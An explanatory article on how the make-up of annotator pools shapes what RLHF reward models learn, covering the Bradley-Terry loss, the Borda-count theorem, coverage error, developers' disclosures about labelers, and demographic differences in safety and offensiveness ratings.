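# How the Choice of Annotators Shapes What a Reward Model Learns

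## What is a reward model trained on, and who supplies the labels?

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, called the score. The higher the score, the more likely people are to prefer that response. Companies that build chatbots rely on reward models because nobody has a formula for a good answer, but most people can compare two answers and pick the one they prefer. The model learns from many thousands of these choices to predict which answer people will pick, and it can then score responses that no person will read.

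The whole method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It began with simulated robots and video games and became famous with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow a user's questions. They then collect people's preferences and train a reward model on them, and finally they adjust the language model so that its responses earn higher scores from the reward model. The people who supply the preferences form the annotator pool, and each of their judgments is a preference label. They were recruited through particular platforms and in particular countries, and other people might have chosen differently. How much does the make-up of the pool affect the scores, and can the scores represent anything beyond the preferences of the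 people who could be recruited?

### From one choice to a changed chatbot

Suppose a user writes that their mother wants to move in and asks whether to say yes. A language model produces two responses. Response A discusses money, privacy and care, and leaves the decision to the user. Response B recommends saying yes because family comes first, and adds advice on preparing a room. An annotator reads both and picks A.

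Each comparison is stored as a prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one. This record leaves out the annotator's reasons and sometimes the strength of the preference. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an early account of RLHF at Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) let annotators mark how strongly they preferred one response, but discarded the comparisons with the weakest preferences and gave the rest equal weight.

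The reward model that learns from these records starts as a language model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. For the reward model, OpenAI took a version of GPT-3 that it had already trained on human-written demonstrations, removed the final layer, which turns the model's internal state into words, and had the model output a single number instead.

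To get from two scores to a prediction about a person's choice, developers usually use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,A)-r(x,B))}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $A$ and $B$ are the two responses, $r(x,A)$ and $r(x,B)$ are their scores, $e$ is the constant 2.718…, and the left-hand side is the probability that an annotator prefers $A$ to $B$. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead for $A$ gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so a score of 1.3 means nothing by itself. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to choose a zero point, and they used the average score of the demonstrations their annotators had written.

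Training compares this prediction with the annotator's choice. Suppose the annotator chose A, but the reward model initially gives A a score of 0.2 and B a score of 0.6. The difference is −0.4, so the predicted probability that the annotator chooses A is 0.40. The loss, which training tries to minimize, is the negative logarithm of that probability, here 0.91. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss, which raises A's score and lowers B's. If later rounds bring the scores to 0.9 and −0.1, the probability rises to 0.73 and the loss falls to 0.31. If the annotator had chosen B, training would have moved the scores in the opposite direction. The same parameters produce the scores for all prompts, so the adjustment also affects scores for prompts this annotator never saw, especially similar ones.

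For InstructGPT, annotators ranked between four and nine responses at a time, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs for each prompt. Simplified a little, the loss over the whole dataset is the average of the losses on the single pairs:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln\left(1+e^{-(r_\theta(x_i,a_i)-r_\theta(x_i,b_i))}\right)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the reward model's parameters, $N$ for the number of pairs, $x_i$ for the prompt of pair number $i$, and $a_i$ and $b_i$ for its winner and loser. Each term of the sum is the negative logarithm of the Bradley–Terry probability that the winner wins. No symbol in the formula stands for the annotator. Two people who disagree about the mother's move enter it as two contradictory records of the same kind.

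In the last step the chatbot writes responses to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. The core of what Ouyang and colleagues maximized is

$$r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi^{\text{RL}}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}$$

in which $\pi^{\text{RL}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the chatbot in training gives to response $y$, and $\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability that its starting version gave to it. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the starting version, and $\beta$ sets its size. If the labels favored responses like A, the finished chatbot will hand such decisions back to the user more often. Nobody labels anything at this stage. OpenAI ran it on 31,000 prompts without human labels, with the reward model as the stand-in for the annotators.

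Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the chatbot on the same preference labels without a separate reward model. It keeps the Bradley–Terry formula but scores each response by how much more likely the chatbot is to produce it than its starting version was.

### What a large sample cannot repair

Pollsters have long had to think about who answers their questions, and their vocabulary fits the annotator pool well. The standard example is the 1936 American presidential election. The magazine *The Literary Digest* mailed about ten million mock ballots, mostly to addresses from telephone directories and car registrations, and got more than two million back. The Republican, Alf Landon, received about 57% of the mock votes for the two main candidates, but Franklin Roosevelt won the election with 60.8% of the vote to Landon's 36.5%.

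The target population, the people whose preferences a survey should represent, was the American electorate. The sampling frame, the people the magazine could reach in practice, was everyone on its lists. In the middle of the Depression, people with a telephone or a car were better off than the average voter and leaned Republican. The error caused by such a mismatch between frame and population is called coverage error. The magazine had another problem, since fewer than a quarter of the people who received a ballot returned it, and those who did favored Landon more than those who did not.

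With two million ballots, chance alone would have moved the result by less than a tenth of a percentage point, but the poll missed by nearly twenty points. George Gallup's far smaller final poll put Roosevelt at 53.8%, which was seven points too low but still had him winning. Another million ballots from the same lists would not have helped the *Digest*, because its procedure was measuring the wrong quantity. Statisticians use the term estimand for the quantity that a procedure settles on as its data grow without limit. The *Digest*'s estimand was support for Landon among people on its lists who were inclined to mail back a ballot.

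A reward model has an estimand too, and for a single pair of responses it is easy to work out. If 70% of a pool would choose response A, the upward and downward pushes on the scores cancel when the predicted probability reaches 0.70, which happens at a score gap of 0.85 in A's favor. In a pool where only 40% would choose A, they cancel at a gap of 0.41 in favor of B, and the ranking flips. More labels from the first pool pin down the 0.85 more exactly and bring it no closer to the second pool's answer. (With many responses and annotators who disagree, the quantity is less obvious and has to do with the Borda count, an option's average rate of winning against the other options.)

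The sampling frame for preference labels is usually the workers registered on a platform who meet its entry conditions. The target population is harder to define. It might be the chatbot's users or everyone the chatbot affects, and these groups are very different.

### The pools behind the first assistants

The papers that established RLHF for language models described their labelers. Those labeler pools are no longer current, but they are among the few that developers have described in any detail.

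For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI. It chose them using a screening test that measured, among other things, how well they agreed with its researchers. Most were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and more than 96% of the dataset was in English. To save money, OpenAI collected only one contractor's label for most comparisons, so the data seldom show where a second contractor would have disagreed. Where Ouyang and colleagues measured agreement, contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

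The InstructGPT researchers also tested whether the reward model had only memorized its annotators' tastes. They split the contractors into five groups, trained on the labels from four and predicted the choices of the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6%, against 72.4% for annotators whose labels the model had seen. A further set of contractors, who had supplied no training data and taken no screening test, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original ones. These results are decent evidence that the model had learned something its annotators shared. They are not evidence about anyone else, because all of these people came through the same vendors, and a test within one sampling frame cannot reveal coverage error.

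Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had aligned the model to a particular group, which included themselves because they had written the labeling instructions and settled doubtful cases in a shared chat room. The prompts also came from a limited group, mostly OpenAI's customers. For most of the project, the company admitted customers from a waitlist that began with its own employees' contacts.

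Anthropic recruited annotators for its helpfulness and harmlessness data from a narrower geographic area and gave them looser instructions. Bai and colleagues invited US workers who held a "master" qualification on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and added others from Upwork. They limited the pool to the United States because they had tried the general and international Mechanical Turk workforce and judged its work considerably worse, based on spot checks rather than a systematic study.

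The annotators talked with the models and, at each turn, chose the more helpful of two responses or, when they were trying to provoke bad behavior, the more harmful one. Anthropic mostly let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They produced about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. When the researchers checked, roughly 20 people were producing about 80% of the data. If that share held for the whole dataset, those people made around 6,500 choices each on average. Membership shifted during the project, so the true figure may well differ, but a dataset this large can depend mostly on the judgment of a small group. On a sample of about 320 comparisons, Anthropic's researchers agreed with these workers only about 63% of the time.

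Bai and colleagues also compared the Bradley–Terry probabilities with the annotators' choices, and the two matched very well on the helpfulness data. They concluded that a chatbot with a higher score would please its users at a predictable rate "if they are well-represented by our crowdworker distribution". This check cannot show whether users meet that condition.

A companion paper, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), gives some idea of who the workers were. It covers Anthropic's adversarial testing, for which the company recruited 324 workers in the United States, 307 of them on Mechanical Turk. Of those who took part, 79% described themselves as White, close to the census figure of 75.8%, but 66% had at least a college degree, twice the census share of 32.9%. About 50 of the workers made roughly 80% of the attacks. A pool can thus resemble the country on one trait and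 differ from it on another. Counting workers by trait also hides the influence of the busiest ones, who have more weight in the loss because each label they supply is counted.

Other developers found similar skews. The annotators for OpenAI's earlier paper, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), varied in nationality, age and education but were "more likely to be White and American". *LaMDA* (2022), on Google's dialogue model, lists 116 participants in the safety labeling and notes that people aged 25 to 34 were over-represented among its crowdworkers, as expected from how Google recruited them.

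### What developers disclose now

Preference labels play a smaller part in training than they did in 2022. Lambert describes RLHF as now one component of a longer training sequence. For mathematics, code and other tasks with checkable answers, developers use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer without using human preferences. Preference training still shapes style and subtler qualities that are hard to measure, and people probably differ in how they judge these.

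It has become harder to find out who supplies the labels. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, graded 13 developers on how much they publish, and the average fell from 58 points out of 100 in 2024 to about 41. They had rewritten many of the criteria in between, so part of the fall may reflect a harder test, but training data was among the topics companies disclosed least about. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* shows how one company scored on disclosures about annotators. To earn the point for labor practices, a developer had to state the workers' pay, any country where at least a quarter of them live, and their protections. Anthropic published standards for the workers' wellbeing but neither pay nor countries, and scored zero. It also scored zero on the sources of its human-generated data. The data came from internal teams and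 various outside vendors, and the company called further details proprietary.

The disclosures of 2026 name the kinds of contributors but give few other details about them. In the July system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic writes that workers from "data work platforms" do preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, but doesn't give their number, countries or demographics. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for the same model confirms that the company used preference data in reinforcement learning, but doesn't describe the annotators. It also mentions data from employees' use of internal versions and chats that users had reported through thumbs and feedback buttons or had otherwise agreed to share. In October, Anthropic (2026) listed user data and synthetic data on its Transparency Hub among the sources for its Claude 5.5 models, without mentioning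 annotators.

OpenAI's documents give even less detail on this point. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) mentions data from the company's vendors, from "experienced professionals" who helped represent real office work, and from people using ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex. It does not specify whether the professionals compared responses, wrote model answers, or did both. It also does not mention preference labels or the number, countries or demographics of the people who produced any of the data. California has required a separate disclosure since January 2026, and the law firm Goodwin (2026) expected many other developers to base theirs on what OpenAI and Anthropic filed. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* refers to "human trainers and researchers" without further detail.

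Users who click a feedback button are also a pool of annotators, and a self-selected one. AI models supply labels too. In constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic published in 2022, a language model uses written principles to pick the better of two responses, so the label reflects whoever wrote the principles and whatever shaped the model. Anthropic still describes human trainers who review Claude's responses, alongside its training on a written constitution. Both companies acknowledge using synthetic data from AI models, but neither summary says what share of the preference labels came from models rather than people.

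The European Union's disclosure form partly explains this silence. Since August 2, 2026, the EU has enforced a duty to publish such summaries, using a form that the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) presents as a common minimal baseline. The form has headings for public datasets, licensed and other private data, web crawling, user data and synthetic data, but none for the people who label. OpenAI listed its vendors and professionals under "other sources", while Anthropic used that section for printed texts it had acquired. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, which tracks these filings, has found 80 summaries, including some from Google, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek, and lists 46 models for which it could find none.

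## What does a reward model estimate when annotators disagree?

For a single pair of responses, a reward model estimates the share $p$ of the pool that prefers A to B, expressed as a gap between their scores:

$$r(x,A)-r(x,B)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The gap is 0.41 when 60% of the pool prefers A and 0.85 when 70% does. Starting from 60%, a developer could roughly double the gap by replacing annotators who prefer B, a tenth of the pool, with people who prefer A. Both responses would be the same and nobody would have changed their mind, so a larger gap doesn't necessarily mean that A is better by a wider margin.

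Different pools can also produce the same gap. For example, 60% of the annotators might always choose A while the other 40% always choose B, or every annotator might be torn and pick A 60% of the time. The labels look identical in both cases. The Bradley–Terry formula describes the second pool, since it uses one set of scores for everyone and models the remaining variation as random.

### Annotator identity as hidden context

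In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out what a reward model trained with the formula learns when annotators disagree. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a label but isn't given to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity, a lapse of attention, or the instruction the annotator was following. For example, Anthropic's early data mixed comparisons for helpfulness with comparisons for harmlessness, and a reward model trained on both isn't given the instruction behind each comparison.

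In their model, each type of annotator $z$ has its own utility $u(a,z)$ for a response $a$, a number for how much that type values it. The types occur with a distribution $D_z$. For each comparison, chance draws a type from $D_z$, and an annotator of that type picks the response with the higher utility, or tosses a coin if the two are equal. The probability that $a$ beats $b$ is then

$$p(a,b)=\Pr_{z\sim D_z}\big[u(a,z)>u(b,z)\big]+\tfrac{1}{2}\Pr_{z\sim D_z}\big[u(a,z)=u(b,z)\big]$$

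The make-up of the pool affects the reward model through $D_z$. Because $D_z$ describes labels rather than people, annotators who label more have more influence. The reward model has to give each response one score without knowing $z$, so it has to combine the types' preferences by some rule.

### The Borda theorem

That rule is the Borda count, which ranks options by their average win rate. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss scores $a$ above $b$ exactly when $a$ has the higher Borda count. Their proof assumes unlimited labels, pairs drawn uniformly at random from a finite set of responses, and a model that can give any response any score.

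The argument is short. Write $\hat r$ for the fitted scores and $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ for the Bradley–Terry curve. At the lowest possible loss, nudging any one score up or down brings no improvement, which means that for every response $a$

$$\sum_{c\neq a}\sigma\big(\hat r(a)-\hat r(c)\big)=\sum_{c\neq a}p(a,c)$$

The right-hand side adds up how often $a$ really beats each rival, and the left-hand side adds up how often the scores predict that it will. The two can differ on any single pair, but the totals have to match. Now add one half to both sides, for an imaginary contest between $a$ and itself. Every response then faces the same list of opponents, and against a fixed list a higher score always means more predicted wins. Since predicted wins equal real wins in total, ordering the responses by score and ordering them by wins give the same result. (The proof also covers training with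 a small penalty on large scores, which guarantees that a lowest point exists.)

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the equation to a 1929 paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments. Halpern and colleagues also give a version of the theorem for when some responses appear more often than others. Beating a common response then counts for more than beating a rare one.

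No working reward model meets the assumptions exactly. Developers often collect a single label per pair, and the model has to use the same parameters for all its scores. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) shows that a model that scores responses by a weighted sum of fixed features cannot reproduce the Borda ranking in general. Halpern and colleagues explain that such a model can even give the lower score to a response that every annotator prefers, because the same weights have to fit many other comparisons. The proof relies on a specially constructed case, though, and real reward models usually adjust their features during training too. The Borda theorem is best read as a description of what the training objective favors when limited data and shared parameters don't interfere.

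### Two groups and three responses

In the earlier example, a user's mother wants to move in. Response A leaves the decision to the user, and response B recommends saying yes and gives reasons and practical advice. We can add a response C that just says yes. Group 1 thinks people should make up their own minds and ranks the responses A, B, C. Group 2 thinks family comes first and ranks them B, C, A.

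Suppose group 1 supplies 60% of the labels. A beats B and C 60% of the time each, for an average win rate of 0.60. B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, for an average of 0.70. C beats A 40% of the time and never beats B, for an average of 0.20. The reward model ranks B first, although a majority of the pool prefers A to B.

| Group 1's share of labels | Win rates of A, B, C | Fitted scores of A, B, C (C set to 0) | Ranked first |
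|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60, 0.70, 0.20 | 1.24, 1.55, 0 | B |
| 66.7% | 0.67, 0.67, 0.17 | 1.61, 1.61, 0 | A and B tie |
| 70% | 0.70, 0.65, 0.15 | 1.82, 1.66, 0 | A |

If a share $g$ of the annotators comes from group 1, A's win rate is $g$ and B's is $1-g/2$, so A has the higher win rate only when $g$ is above two thirds. Training would therefore push a chatbot toward B if 65% of the annotators came from group 1, but toward A if 68% did.

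The fitted scores at 60% also show how much information is lost when each response gets a single score. They imply that A beats B 42% of the time and C 78% of the time, but A actually beats each of them 60% of the time. The two errors cancel, so A's average win rate is still 60%. No three scores could match the win rates for all three pairs.

There is a case for ranking B first, since B is nobody's last choice, while 40% of the pool likes A least. As Halpern and colleagues put it, Borda rewards broadly acceptable options and penalizes polarizing ones, and its critics object that it favors the bland over the distinctive. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) sides with the critics. In its example, five people rank colors, and Borda picks red even though three of them put blue first.

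C's role is harder to defend. Every annotator in both groups thinks C is worse than B. But if the developer removes C, A leads B by the same 0.41 as before when 60% of annotators prefer A. C helps B because B always beats it, while A loses to it 40% of the time. At the same 60%, with A and B equally common, A keeps its lead as long as C makes up less than a fifth of the responses drawn for comparison. So the ranking depends on the annotator pool and on the mix of responses the developer shows it, including how many are near-copies of one answer.

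Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, proved that DPO, the method that skips the separate reward model, also follows the Borda count. They then tested how often the mix of options matters with real opinions, using 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys rather than chatbot responses. They estimated how much different groups of respondents valued each answer option, and calculated Borda rankings while varying how often each option came up for comparison. The ranking changed for 306 questions, about 20%, and the top option changed for 136. For half of the 306, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability between options was enough to change the ranking. The researchers were looking for mixes that would change the ranking, and found none for the other 80% of questions.

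With three groups of annotators, the majority's preferences can form a Condorcet cycle. If equal thirds of the pool rank the responses A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) treats such cycles as what separates preferences that a reward model can represent from those it cannot. If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, each response wins half its comparisons and all three get the same score. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses a similar cycle to show that the scores depend on which pairs are in the dataset. For example, if annotators never compare A with C, the model predicts from the other two pairs that A beats C 80% of the time, even though two thirds of the pool prefer C.

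### Other rules for the same votes

Developers can change the rule without changing the pool. Some collect several labels for each pair and train only on the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues note that this turns Borda into the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many head-to-head contests they win. In the example with two groups, A then comes first whenever group 1 has more than half the labels. The make-up of the pool still decides the outcome, but the threshold moves from two thirds to one half, and a group below it has no influence. Changing the loss function can also change the rule. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) constructs losses that correspond to several classical voting rules. Other researchers have proposed methods that give each group influence in proportion to its size.

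In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) defend the standard method by proving that RLHF respects pairwise majorities under mild assumptions. This result might help explain why RLHF works well in practice. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), the key condition is that a single evaluator labels each comparison. Developers often collect labels that way, but the majority label for each pair is then one person's choice, and most of the annotator pool might have chosen differently.

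The Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. Suppose group 1, with 60% of the labels, pretends to prefer C to B. B's win rate falls from 0.70 to 0.40, C's rises to 0.50, and A wins with 0.60. To do this reliably, annotators would have to know what the others prefer. Most paid workers have little reason to try, though users who know their feedback trains a chatbot may have more.

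### Numbers of people and size of stakes

The Borda count scores a response by how often it wins, regardless of how much the result matters to anyone. The usual alternative is average utility, the mean of what each person gains or loses. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the difference with a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from wealthier families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. But a poorer student may need that information to be able to afford college.

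If 80% of users lose 1 unit of utility when the chatbot mentions the grant and the other 20%, the poorer students, gain 10, mentioning it raises average utility by 1.2. But 80% of the labels favor leaving it out, so the reward model scores mentioning it 1.39 lower. If the poorer students gain only 2 units, mentioning the grant lowers average utility by 0.4, but the labels are the same. No method that uses only these labels can distinguish the two cases. The same idea underlies another of the paper's theorems, which states that comparisons with hidden context cannot in general reveal which response has the higher average utility, no matter how many are collected.

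The two rules often produce the same ranking, though. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that they do so if people's departures from the average are independent from one response to the next and follow the same distribution for every response, apart from some unusual distributions. Random disagreement is therefore mostly harmless, but the rankings can differ when disagreement is tied to particular responses, as when one group has much more at stake in them than another. Pools that differ in income, religion or nationality could plausibly disagree in this way.

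A small simulation in the same paper shows the contrast, using numbers between 0 and 1 as the options. Everyone valued an option below 0.8 at its own number. Above 0.8, half the people valued it at twice its number and the other half at zero, so average utility rose smoothly across the whole range. But the Borda count dropped from about 0.90 to 0.45 at 0.8, where opinions split, and the scores learned by ordinary preference training followed the Borda count closely.

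One reason for the drop is that Borda effectively replaces each person's utility with a percentile, the share of options that this person likes less. A percentile cannot go above 100, however strongly somebody feels. This cap can hurt a minority with a lot at stake, but it also limits the influence of people with extreme preferences, and the paper warns that catering to them "could be quite dangerous". Average utility requires a common scale for comparing one person's gains with another's, and there is no agreed way to construct one. Shirali and colleagues favor the average because, under some technical conditions, weighted sums of people's rewards are the only combinations whose ranking does not depend on arbitrary features of how each person's reward is written down. They accept that whether to weight people equally is a social and political choice.

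### How much average utility can go missing

The grant example assumed that people always pick the response they value more. Real annotators choose less consistently when they value two responses almost equally. If someone picks A 99% of the time, they probably prefer it more strongly than if they pick it 55% of the time. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) therefore assume that each person's choices follow their own Bradley–Terry model, and examine how much of the problem remains.

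Distortion measures how much average utility a method can lose. It is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers, in the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 1 means the method always achieves the best possible average, and 2 means it may deliver only half of that. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and a number $\beta$ sets how reliably people choose the response they value more. At $\beta=5$, someone who values one response at 1 and the other at 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time, but only 62% of the time if the values differ by 0.1.

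Part of the loss is unavoidable. Suppose, at $\beta=5$, that 20% of people value A at 1 and B at 0, while the other 80% value B at 0.1 and A at 0. The minority's near-certain votes and the majority's lukewarm ones balance out almost perfectly, and A wins about 50% of comparisons. Average utility is 0.20 for A and 0.08 for B. Swap the names of the responses and the labels look the same, so no method can tell which is the valuable one. With a long list of responses, only one of which has a devoted minority behind it, a method would have to guess, and it would nearly always guess wrong. When each person supplies one comparison, this puts a floor under the distortion of every possible method:

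$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

The floor is 1.08 at $\beta=1$, 2.53 at $\beta=5$ and about 5 at $\beta=10$, even with unlimited data. The Borda count can do worse than the floor, but never worse than the floor squared, which is 6.4 at $\beta=5$. The same is true of RLHF when there is no limit on how far the chatbot can move from its starting version.

In practice, a penalty keeps the chatbot close to its starting version, and Gölz and colleagues found that RLHF's distortion can then grow exponentially with $\beta$. If annotators mostly compare responses A and B with a third response, C, which the starting chatbot almost never produces, the scores of A and B depend mainly on how each does against C. A tiny group that loves B can then raise its score above A's, even if A's average utility is much higher. Because the penalty keeps the chatbot from moving far enough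 to produce C, only A and B remain, and training favors B.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, reports a more reassuring result. RLHF can produce a model nearly as useful on average as the best possible one when responses appear in the training data as often as the starting chatbot would produce them. If these frequencies differ, some loss is unavoidable, but it stays moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. The exponential result relied on an extreme mismatch, and Gölz and colleagues had left the matched case open. A developer who collects comparisons on the chatbot's own recent output is probably much closer to the matched case.

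Nash learning from human feedback is an alternative that always reaches the floor. Instead of scoring responses, it looks for a mix of responses that no other mix would beat in a head-to-head comparison across the population. Its guarantee covers the population as a whole but not each group in it. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extended the guarantee to every group in a chosen list by letting the chatbot respond differently to users from different groups. They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, simulating one comparison per person. The distortion for the worst-off group averaged 1.28 with Nash learning and 1.08 with their method. Rating coffees is very different from judging political advice, but the result for Nash learning suggests that ordinary disagreements may cause far less distortion than the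 worst cases allow.

Knowing which labels came from the same person also helps. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some conditions on the structure of people's preferences, two comparisons from each annotator are enough to identify the types of people in the pool and how common each type is. Shirali and colleagues tested a more demanding approach on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, using three simulated types of user who wanted long, short or medium-length texts. An ordinary reward model matched the average preference of the three types on 89.6% of test pairs, while a model trained on labels that all three types agreed on reached 93.9%. The gain is modest, and it requires the developer to know the types in advance and obtain labels from each.

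### More labels from the same pool

More labels make the estimate more precise, but they don't remove any of these limits. If 60% of a pool prefers A, the true score gap between A and B is about 0.41. An estimate from 100 independent labels has a 95% margin of error of about 0.40, so the two scores might come out nearly equal. With 10,000 labels the margin shrinks to about 0.04, but the gap being estimated is still 0.41.

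However, labels from the same person are not independent, which matters a lot when a few annotators supply most of the labels, as in Anthropic's early data. Suppose a developer draws 20 annotators at random from a population in which 70% belong to group 1, and all of them label equally often. A would rank first if the whole population did the labeling. With 20 annotators, A ranks first only if at least 14 come from group 1. In 39% of draws fewer than 14 do, and B ranks first instead. The developer could lower that risk only by recruiting more annotators, not by collecting more labels from each one.

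Recruiting more people does not fix coverage error, though. Suppose a chatbot's users split 70–30 between the groups, but the workers registered on the recruiting platform split 60–40. A random pool of 20 workers ranks A first, as the users would, about a quarter of the time. A pool of 1,000 almost never does, so the reward model almost certainly ranks B first.

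## How much do demographics and nationality explain about how people label?

In the example of the mother's move, everyone in a group ranked the responses the same way. Real groups overlap, so researchers often find that two groups' labels clearly differ on average, even though knowing which group a person belongs to barely helps predict that person's label.

### Why a clear gap can predict so little

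Suppose a developer asks 1,000 people from each of two groups to choose between responses A and B.

| | Choose A | Choose B |
|---|---|---|
| Group X | 600 | 400 |
| Group Y | 450 | 550 |
| Everyone | 1,050 | 950 |

Chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 2 percentage points between samples of this size, so the 15-point gap is almost certainly real. But knowing someone's group helps only a little in guessing what they chose. Guessing A for group X and B for group Y is right 57.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for guessing A for everyone.

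The usual measure of how much a factor explains is $R^2$, its share of the variance in the labels. Write $g$ for group X's share of the pool, $p_X$ and $p_Y$ for the shares of each group that choose A, and $p$ for the share of the whole pool that does. Then

$$p = g\,p_X+(1-g)\,p_Y \qquad\text{and}\qquad R^2=\frac{g(1-g)(p_X-p_Y)^2}{p(1-p)}$$

In the example, $R^2$ is only 2.3% because it depends on the square of the gap. Even a 30-point gap between two equally sized groups would explain only about 9% of the variance if the pool's labels were evenly split overall.

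A reward model's score depends on $p$, however, which changes in proportion to the gap between the groups, not its square. A pool drawn only from group X would rank A first and one drawn only from group Y would rank B first, even though group membership is a poor predictor of an individual's choice. Smaller changes to the pool have less effect. If group X's share rises from 50% to 70%, the share choosing A rises by only 3 points, from 52.5% to 55.5%, which would reverse a ranking only if it was already close.

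### Differences between group averages

The best evidence on group averages comes from people rating how toxic, offensive or unsafe a text was, rather than choosing between two responses. Most of the well-known datasets date from 2021 to 2024 and cover social media posts or now-obsolete chatbots.

In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts. Five expressed prejudice against Black people, five were in African American English, and five contained swearwords. On a five-point scale, Black participants rated the prejudiced posts 3.85 for offensiveness on average, and White participants rated them 3.59, a difference of 0.30 standard deviations. If ratings in both groups followed bell curves of the same width, a random Black participant would give a higher rating than a random White one about 58% of the time, where 50% would mean no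 difference.

Which group gives higher ratings can also depend on the text. Participants who were more conservative found the prejudiced posts less offensive than liberals did, but found the posts in African American English more offensive. A conservative pool would therefore be more lenient on some posts and stricter on others.

In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens (2023) used a sample that matched the US population on sex, age and race to build a dataset called POPQUORN. The 262 raters scored 1,500 Reddit comments for offensiveness on a five-point scale, and each comment received about nine ratings. After adjustment for age, gender and education, Black raters scored the same comments about 0.29 points higher than White raters did. People aged 60 to 64 scored them 0.31 points higher than the youngest adults did. Men and women did not differ clearly, whereas Sap and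 colleagues had found that women rated the prejudiced posts as more offensive than men did.

These estimates are less certain than they look, because each participant rated 50 comments and the analysis did not account for the similarity among one person's ratings. Pei and Jurgens also found that White raters' averages matched the comments' original scores more closely (a correlation of 0.66) than Black or Asian raters' averages (about 0.4), and inferred that the original annotators were probably White. But a sample that mirrors the US population has many more White members. Averages for the smaller groups come from fewer ratings per comment, so they would match the original scores less well even if race had no effect on ratings.

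Chatbot safety is closer to what reward models learn. For *DICES Dataset* (2023), Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues recruited 123 Americans, roughly balanced by race, gender and age, to rate 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. Every rater judged every conversation, and the researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, leaving 104. With that many raters, they could compare groups on a single conversation, which the usual three to five raters per item would not allow.

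*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from these data in which a user proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promises to wait. Of the 25 White raters, 36% called this unsafe, compared with 70% of the 23 Black raters. But when Homan and colleagues analyzed about 101,000 ratings of 1,340 conversations, including ratings by people in India, they found no clear effect of race by itself, only in combination with gender. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to report a problem, and East Asian women were less likely to. Some of these subgroups contained very few people, so the exact effect sizes are uncertain.

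One of the largest differences in the DICES data is between Google's safety specialists and ordinary raters, rather than between demographic groups. Both labeled the same 350 conversations, and the specialists' verdict differed from the raters' majority on 34% of them. In nearly all of these cases, the specialists called unsafe a conversation that the majority called safe. Replacing ordinary raters with specialists might therefore change the labels more than rebalancing the raters by race or age.

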